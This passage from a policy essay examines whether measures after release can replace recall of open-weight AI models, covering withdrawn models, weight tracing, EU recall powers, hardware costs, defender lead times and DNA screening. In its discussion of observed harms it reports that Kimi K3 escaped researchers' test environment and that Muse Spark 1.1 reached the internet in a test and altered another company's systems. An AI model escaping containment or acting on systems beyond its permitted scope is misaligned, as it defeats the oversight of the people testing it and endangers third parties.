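A developer could combine the two approaches by applying an absolute limit to any model even slightly more dangerous than those already public, and using marginal risk only for true equivalents. This would stop the gradual increase in risk without banning harmless duplicates. The developer would have to prove equivalence on cost and ease of use as well as test scores, and treat differences within the tests' margin of error as real. A cautious developer might still wait for a reckless one to publish first, but it would not have added to the danger itself.

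## Whether anything after release can take the place of recall

A developer can apply a sensible standard and still find later that publishing a model was a mistake, because people keep learning what a model can do after its release. Several companies have tried to withdraw a model after its weights had spread. None managed to remove it, although some made it harder to get.

### What happened when companies withdrew models

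Microsoft researchers published WizardLM-2, a family of language models, on 15 April 2024, and Microsoft deleted it within hours. Android Authority reported that the team apologised the next day for having "accidentally missed" toxicity testing, a required check for abusive or offensive output. By then several people had downloaded the model and posted copies on GitHub and Hugging Face. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* concluded that nobody could now remove it from the internet.

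The deletion also drew attention to the model. OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B* describes a surge of interest from people who assumed that a withdrawn model must be toxic. OctoAI, which rented out access to open models, had begun hosting WizardLM-2 just before Microsoft withdrew it and kept hosting it afterwards. It had a partner run the missing test and reported a score of 98.3 for WizardLM-2, compared with 89.5 for the model Microsoft had built it on (higher is better). OctoAI had a commercial reason to publish a good result, but there is also no sign that Microsoft had found a serious fault.

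People kept downloading the re-posted copies. One copy was downloaded 9,808 times in a single month, according to its Hugging Face page, *WizardLM-2-8x22B*. Hosting companies kept the model available for two and a half years after Microsoft deleted it. No provider has served it since 18 November 2026, according to *WizardLM-2 8x22B*, its listing on the hosted-model marketplace OpenRouter, but anyone can still run a private copy.

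Meta had the law on its side when it tried to contain its language model LLaMA, but it had little success. It announced the model on 24 February 2023 and gave the weights only to researchers who applied. On 3 March somebody posted them on BitTorrent, where users send pieces of a file directly to one another, so there was no central site to shut down. Hugging Face removed copies at Meta's request a few days later. By then the programmer Georgi Gerganov was about to release software that ran the smallest version on a laptop.

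In a copyright notice dated 20 March, Meta (2023) asked GitHub to take down a script that helped people download LLaMA's weights. GitHub applied the notice to the script and all users' copies of it, 403 repositories in total. That made LLaMA harder to find for people who relied on GitHub, but it didn't affect the copies on BitTorrent. Meta could at least claim that nobody had permission to distribute the weights. Microsoft had published WizardLM-2 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which gives anyone permanent permission to copy and redistribute a work, so it would have had trouble demanding that people delete their copies.

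Later withdrawals followed the same pattern. In August 2024 the company Runway deleted the image model Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face without a public explanation, and users soon uploaded a copy. In late 2025, after a US senator complained that Gemma had invented a criminal allegation about her, Google removed its open Gemma models from its AI Studio website but left the weights available for download.

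A closed developer can do far more after release, because it can switch off every copy of a model at once. On 12 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

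### Whom each substitute reaches

Ending downloads mostly affects people who don't yet have a copy and won't look hard for one. The UK AI Security Institute thinks this can still slow the spread of a harmful model. It helps more the sooner the developer finds the fault. An hour after release, only a few people may have the weights, though any one of them could post a copy, and within three months thousands of companies and hobbyists may have them.

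The institute also suggests replacing a withdrawn model with a safer version, so that the old one becomes obsolete sooner. This reaches honest users and the companies that build products for them, but not someone who wants the old model because of its flaw. The replacement also has to be good enough to attract users, and if the developer makes it more capable for that reason, it needs its own safety case.

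Tracing altered copies could help hosting sites and investigators. A file's digital fingerprint identifies only exact copies, because it changes completely if a single weight changes. More elaborate methods compare the weights. Fine-tuning usually leaves most weights close to their original values, so a site can often recognise an altered copy of a withdrawn model even under a new name. Developers can also plant a pattern in the weights that is meant to survive further training.

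The UK AI Security Institute compares these tracing methods to fingerprinting in criminal investigations, and thinks the main obstacle is getting hosting platforms to adopt them. People can defeat the methods with some effort, for example by rearranging the weights without changing the output. Tse and colleagues add that restrictions on using the original model often disappear when somebody uploads an altered version. Tracing could correct that on a public site, but it can't find a copy that never leaves a private computer.

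A government has the most influence over a released model through hosting sites and cloud companies. MacCarthy (2026) argues in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that a US ban on a dangerous model could reach Hugging Face, where people would look for the weights, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose servers they would need to run it. Tse and colleagues likewise see platforms as the natural place for identity checks and monitoring once the developer has lost control.

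The journalist Tony Peng objects that weights spread around the world in minutes and that a ban would stop only legitimate companies. MacCarthy replies that governments also ban guns, pirated films and child abuse images without eliminating them. He argues that driving a dangerous model underground would make it unattractive to ordinary firms and harder for everyone else to find.

A ban that stops most people works well against common harms but is a poor defence against catastrophic ones. Suppose 10,000 people would download a dangerous model and a ban stops 99 per cent of them. If each would commit a small fraud, the ban prevents nearly all the damage. If one of them wants to start a pandemic, much depends on whether he is among the 100 who still get the model, and a determined attacker is more likely to be among them than a casual one. The comparison with guns also makes the ban look more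 effective than it would be, since somebody has to manufacture and transport each gun, while anyone can copy a file for almost nothing.

MacCarthy accepts that offshore servers and foreign companies are the real gap, and wants the United States and China to cooperate. Cooperation is hard to avoid because Chinese companies run their own hosting sites, such as ModelScope. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, is more sceptical. He told Hall, in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, that restricting American developers was unlikely to stop malicious people elsewhere from obtaining comparable models.

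Export controls have the same difficulty. They regulate what leaves a country or reaches a foreigner, but anyone anywhere can download public weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains that the Biden administration accepted this in its January 2025 rule, which covered advanced chips and the weights of some closed models but excluded published weights. Just Security argues that controls on open models would end open access by forcing developers to check who their users are, and would do little about misuse inside the exporting country. Khawam thinks export controls can still reduce the risk from published models, but only at the right chokepoints. Advanced chips are an obvious candidate, because nobody can copy them like a file.

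The closest technical equivalent to recall would be publishing weights that don't run without permission. Tse and colleagues mention early work on encrypting a model's weights so that a chip can use them only after an authorised decryption step. If the developer stopped giving out keys, every copy would stop working. Nobody has demonstrated this for a leading model, and it would fail permanently if one person extracted the decrypted weights from one chip.

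Letting a developer switch off every copy of a model would also remove much of what people want from open weights, because the model would be closer to a closed one running on other people's machines. A hospital could no longer be sure that its model would work next year. The security team at Hugging Face, which used GLM-5.2 because no provider could withhold it, would have depended on a provider.

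### What the law can order

On paper, the European Union has a legal power close to recall. Under Article 93 of its AI Act, the European Commission may, where "necessary and appropriate", request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict its availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider. A provider that doesn't comply can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to impose such fines since August 2026.

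The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, meaning finished products, and not for models as such, but its definitions suggest what the terms could mean for published weights. Withdrawal aims to stop a product in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall aims to get the product returned, taken out of service or disabled. A developer could meet a demand for withdrawal by deleting its download page and asking other sites to do the same. For recall, it could write to known business customers and publish a warning, but it can't disable copies held by people it doesn't know about. The Act doesn't specify how far the developer's duty extends in that case.

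The power is also directed at the provider, which is usually the original developer. Someone who modifies a model can become a provider, but only if the modification is significant. The Commission's guidelines suggest a threshold of about one-third of the computing used to train the original. Someone who strips out a model's refusals in ten minutes uses far less. Regulators can still act against companies that sell products built on a withdrawn model, so Article 93 could protect many customers in Europe, but it would do little to stop an anonymous attacker.

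In 2026, American officials concentrated on what happens before release. The Trump administration set up a voluntary safety review for advanced models but has published little about it. MacCarthy reports that the review apparently excludes open-weight models, after a campaign by Nvidia and a group representing smaller technology companies. He considers the exclusion a mistake and gives Meta as an example. During a test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet through a testing company's error and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2. Publishing them would apparently exempt that model from the review, although Meta could not then correct every copy.

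MacCarthy is right that exempting open models from review before release leaves out the cases where an early warning is most useful, because nobody can repair those models centrally later. He also proposes banning any model that fails the review. The government could fairly easily enforce such a ban against an American company that hasn't yet published its model, but with a foreign model already in circulation, it would again have to press hosting sites and cloud companies. According to Lawfare, officials have discussed making companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said sanctions are "on the table".

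The "kill switch" that some American lawmakers proposed in 2026 raises the question of which copies it would cover. California's legislature faced the same question in 2024 with SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down. The final text covered only models and altered versions that the developer controlled, so open release would have remained possible, but the bill provided no way to stop copies in other hands. The governor vetoed it. A law that required developers to be able to stop every copy would effectively ban publishing the weights, and lawmakers who propose one should say so.

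### How much the cost of hardware helps

Very large models give some protection simply because they are hard to run. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. If software compresses each to 4 bits, or half a byte, they fill

2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 terabytes.

A common AI chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so ten chips can hold the weights but have almost no room left for the text the model is working on. The table compares Kimi K3 with smaller open models, again at 4 bits per weight, using an illustrative rental price of $4 an hour per chip.

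| Model | Number of weights | Memory for the weights | 141-gigabyte chips needed to hold them | Rent per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 10 | $40 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 336 GB | 3 | $12 |
| WizardLM-2 8x22B | 141 billion | 71 GB | 1 | $4 |
| A 32-billion-weight model trained on R1's outputs | 32 billion | 16 GB | 1, or a good consumer graphics card | $4 or less |

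These are minimum figures. Servers often hold eight chips, so somebody running Kimi K3 would probably rent two servers, at $64 an hour or about $1,500 a day. The 64-chip set-up that Mozilla lists would cost about $6,100 a day. Buying the hardware would cost far more, which keeps out nearly all hobbyists. But renting it for a week is well within a criminal gang's budget, and costs far less than the million dollars that OpenAI assumed an attacker might spend to alter gpt-oss.

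Renting creates a point of control, since the attacker needs an account, a means of payment and several scarce chips. A cloud company that checks its customers' identities might deter some people, and its records could help the police later. But the company usually can't see what a customer does on a rented machine, and legitimate customers rent the same chips. An attacker can also choose a company that makes few checks, or rent through somebody else's business.

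Many people don't rent chips but instead pay a hosting company for each answer. Hall cites a Mozilla finding that seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in August 2026 were open models from China. The companies that run these models could filter and monitor requests much as the developer of a closed model does. Rules for these companies could cover much ordinary use, including use by unskilled people who want to do harm, but they would not cover a group that runs its own copy.

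Distillation lowers the barrier further. In January 2025 DeepSeek published smaller models trained on about 800,000 examples prepared with the help of R1. The version with 32 billion weights solved 72.6 per cent of the problems in an American mathematics competition, compared with 79.8 per cent for R1, which is 21 times larger. The gap was wider on difficult science questions, where the smaller model scored 62.1 per cent and R1 scored 71.5. A small model tends to copy a large one's reasoning better than its knowledge of rare facts, though a search tool can supply some of the missing facts.

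Anyone with access to Kimi K3 could attempt the same in a particular subject. They would need the expensive hardware only while collecting the answers, and could then post a small model for everyone else to use. Hardware costs are therefore a good reason to expect fewer dangerous users in the first months after a release, but not to expect the number to stay low.

### What defenders can do before open models catch up

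Society can still prepare for a dangerous ability that nobody can take back. New abilities have usually appeared first in closed models, and on recent hacking tests the best open models have followed four to seven months later. In that time, developers of closed models can show defenders what the next open models will probably be able to do, and let them use the same ability to find and fix weaknesses.

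How much this achieves depends on how quickly people install the repairs. Suppose a closed model finds a flaw that affects a million computers, programmers take a month to write a fix, and an open model that can find the same flaw appears after five months. Owners then have four months to install the fix. If half the remaining vulnerable computers get it each month, the share left at the end is

(1/2)^4 = 6.25 per cent, or 62,500 computers.

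If it takes six months for half of them to get it, 63 per cent are still vulnerable. The window is the same length in both cases, but most of the benefit is lost in the second.

Phones and web browsers update themselves, but a hospital scanner or the controller of a water pump may run for decades on software that its owner is afraid to change, or whose maker has gone out of business. Attackers can also learn from a fix by comparing the old and new versions of a program to work out what was wrong, and AI models make that comparison faster.

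The WannaCry attack of 2017 did widespread damage even though a fix was already available. Microsoft fixed the flaw in Windows on 14 March. A month later, a group called the Shadow Brokers published a tool that exploited it, apparently stolen from the US National Security Agency. Like an open model's weights, the tool could not be recalled. On 12 May, someone used it to spread a program that locked more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted roughly a third of National Health Service trusts in England. The victims had had 59 days to install the fix. Still, most of the world's Windows computers escaped, many because they had the update.

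The window is useful only to defenders who can get the stronger models. Hanna Foerster, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, told Hall that some providers give special access to people who study defence, but that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get. The restriction is understandable, but people who look for new kinds of attack often discover what defenders need to fix. In small software projects, a volunteer may receive hundreds of flaw reports generated by a model and have only a few hours a week to check them. Closed developers would help more if they sent money and tested fixes along with the lists of flaws.

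Defenders can also prepare for attacks they can't predict by keeping backups offline, dividing networks so that one stolen password doesn't open everything, and giving AI agents only the access they need. Foerster thinks much of the danger comes from the software around a model, which lets it run code and act by itself. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face similarly stresses the permissions an agent receives and the isolated environments it runs in. These limits protect honest companies from their own agents, but an attacker will give a model every permission it can use, so the target's own systems have to restrict what an attacking model can do.

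The window could also disappear. An open developer might reach a dangerous ability first, or a closed developer might not notice an ability until an open model already has it. The present gap may therefore give governments a useful lead, but they can't rely on it as a safeguard.

### Whether biology can be defended as quickly

The case for relying on outside defences is weaker in biology, where Amodei expects them to take years. A software company can send a repair to a billion phones overnight, but nobody can vaccinate people against a virus that doesn't yet exist.

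The Covid-19 record partly supports him. Scientists designed vaccines within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and regulators authorised the first well-tested one before the end of the year, which was unusually fast. But at the end of 2021 only around one person in ten in low-income countries had received a dose. A window of four to seven months would have closed before anyone had a vaccine.

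The best evidence against him concerns an earlier stage of an attack. Many ways of making a dangerous virus require custom-made DNA, which most laboratories order from specialised companies. Those companies can compare each order with the genetic sequences of known pathogens and toxins, and check the customer's identity. This screening works whatever model the attacker has, and companies can improve it in months.

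In a paper published in *Science* in October 2025, researchers led by Microsoft used AI design tools to produce tens of thousands of altered versions of toxins and other harmful proteins, which might still work although their genetic sequences looked different. Screening software missed many of them. The researchers told the software's makers in confidence, and several quickly upgraded their programs, before the paper appeared. The improved programs caught about 97 per cent of the versions most likely to remain dangerous. The process closely resembled finding and fixing a flaw in ordinary software.

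But screening protects people only if suppliers use it well. In a test reported in 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 of them sent the DNA. Suppliers objected that possessing such fragments was legal and that the order came from a genuine biosecurity organisation, so a stranger might have had less success. Still, a determined attacker could order from many companies under a plausible name. Screening has been voluntary in most countries, and some laboratories can now make short pieces of DNA on their own machines.

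Screening also doesn't stop an attacker who takes a pathogen from nature or from a laboratory freezer. Amodei is therefore probably right that the world can't quickly build a full defence against engineered pandemics, but too pessimistic if he means that nothing useful can be done within months. A law requiring every DNA supplier to screen orders would make open models safer and place little burden on honest scientists. Other defences, such as better ventilation, stocks of good masks and routine testing of sewage for new viruses, would also help against natural pandemics. But they take longer, and the people who decide to publish a model can't put them in place.

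A developer therefore has better reasons to publish a model that is somewhat dangerous in hacking than one that is equally dangerous in biology. The hacking model also helps the people who repair software, they can do much of that work before the model is released, and most of the damage is reversible. All of this is less true of a model that helps make a biological virus.

### What harm people have seen so far

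The clearest documented harm from open models is synthetic child sexual abuse material. Casper and colleagues report that altered open image models have become the most common tools for making it. This crime is grave, though different in kind from a pandemic or an attack on a power grid. The case is also a discouraging precedent for substitutes for recall, because offenders keep using the models they have already downloaded, even though many countries ban the material and hosting sites remove models made for it.

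Evidence about mass-casualty weapons consists mainly of demonstrations. MacCarthy describes how Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese open model with its safeguards removed how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic, and the model answered. This shows that the safeguards were gone, but not that the answer was correct or that a novice could have used it. In the 2025 laboratory trial, novices with unfiltered models made little more progress than novices without them.

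Open models have also misbehaved on their own. MacCarthy cites security researchers who reported that Kimi K3 escaped from their test environment, although it didn't break into anybody else's systems. He acknowledges that the most disturbing incidents of 2026 involved closed models. This may be because closed models were more capable. It may also be because their developers keep records and sometimes publish them.

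Misuse of open models is hard to count for the same reason, because only the user has a record of what a private copy does. Tse and colleagues suggest using indirect signs, such as the misuse that companies detect on comparable hosted models, the altered versions that people post in public, and shared reports of incidents. These can reveal kinds of misuse but not how common each kind is. Download figures reveal even less, since the 9,808 downloads of WizardLM-2 in a month might have come from students, criminals, and automated systems that fetch the same file every night.

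A lack of known cases is weak evidence that nobody is misusing an open model. Suppose 50 groups are trying to misuse one, and each has a 2 per cent chance of being caught in a way that identifies the model. The chance that the public hears of none of them is 0.98^50, or about 36 per cent. With 10 groups, it is about 82 per cent. A government that saw no cases therefore could not tell whether there were 50 groups, 10 or none.

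People would notice a successful catastrophic attack, such as one that caused a pandemic or a long national power failure, even if they never learned which model the attackers had used. No public evidence links an event on that scale to an open model. This is good evidence that the models available so far have not made such attacks easy. It is much weaker evidence about future attacks, since the strongest open models of 2026 have been out for only a few months, and a group that downloaded one this autumn may still be learning to use it.
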